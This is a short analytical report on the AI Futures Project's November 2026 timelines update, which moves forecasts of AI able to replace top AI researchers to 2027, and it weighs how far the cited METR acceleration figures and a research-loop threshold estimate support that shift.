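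The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026. Every forecaster in the update now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless society deliberately slows development. Before the update, even the forecaster with the earliest date had given such AI only even odds of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

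The main reason for the change is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. METR had published its figures for Anthropic five days earlier. If the update relies on those figures, it interprets them but adds no independent evidence of the acceleration. To go from improving twice as fast to no longer needing its best researchers, a laboratory would also need AI to master the judgment that people still supply, within about a year. Separately, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop can sustain itself only if each point on the capability index adds about 15 percent more research effort, and no company has yet measured that gain.
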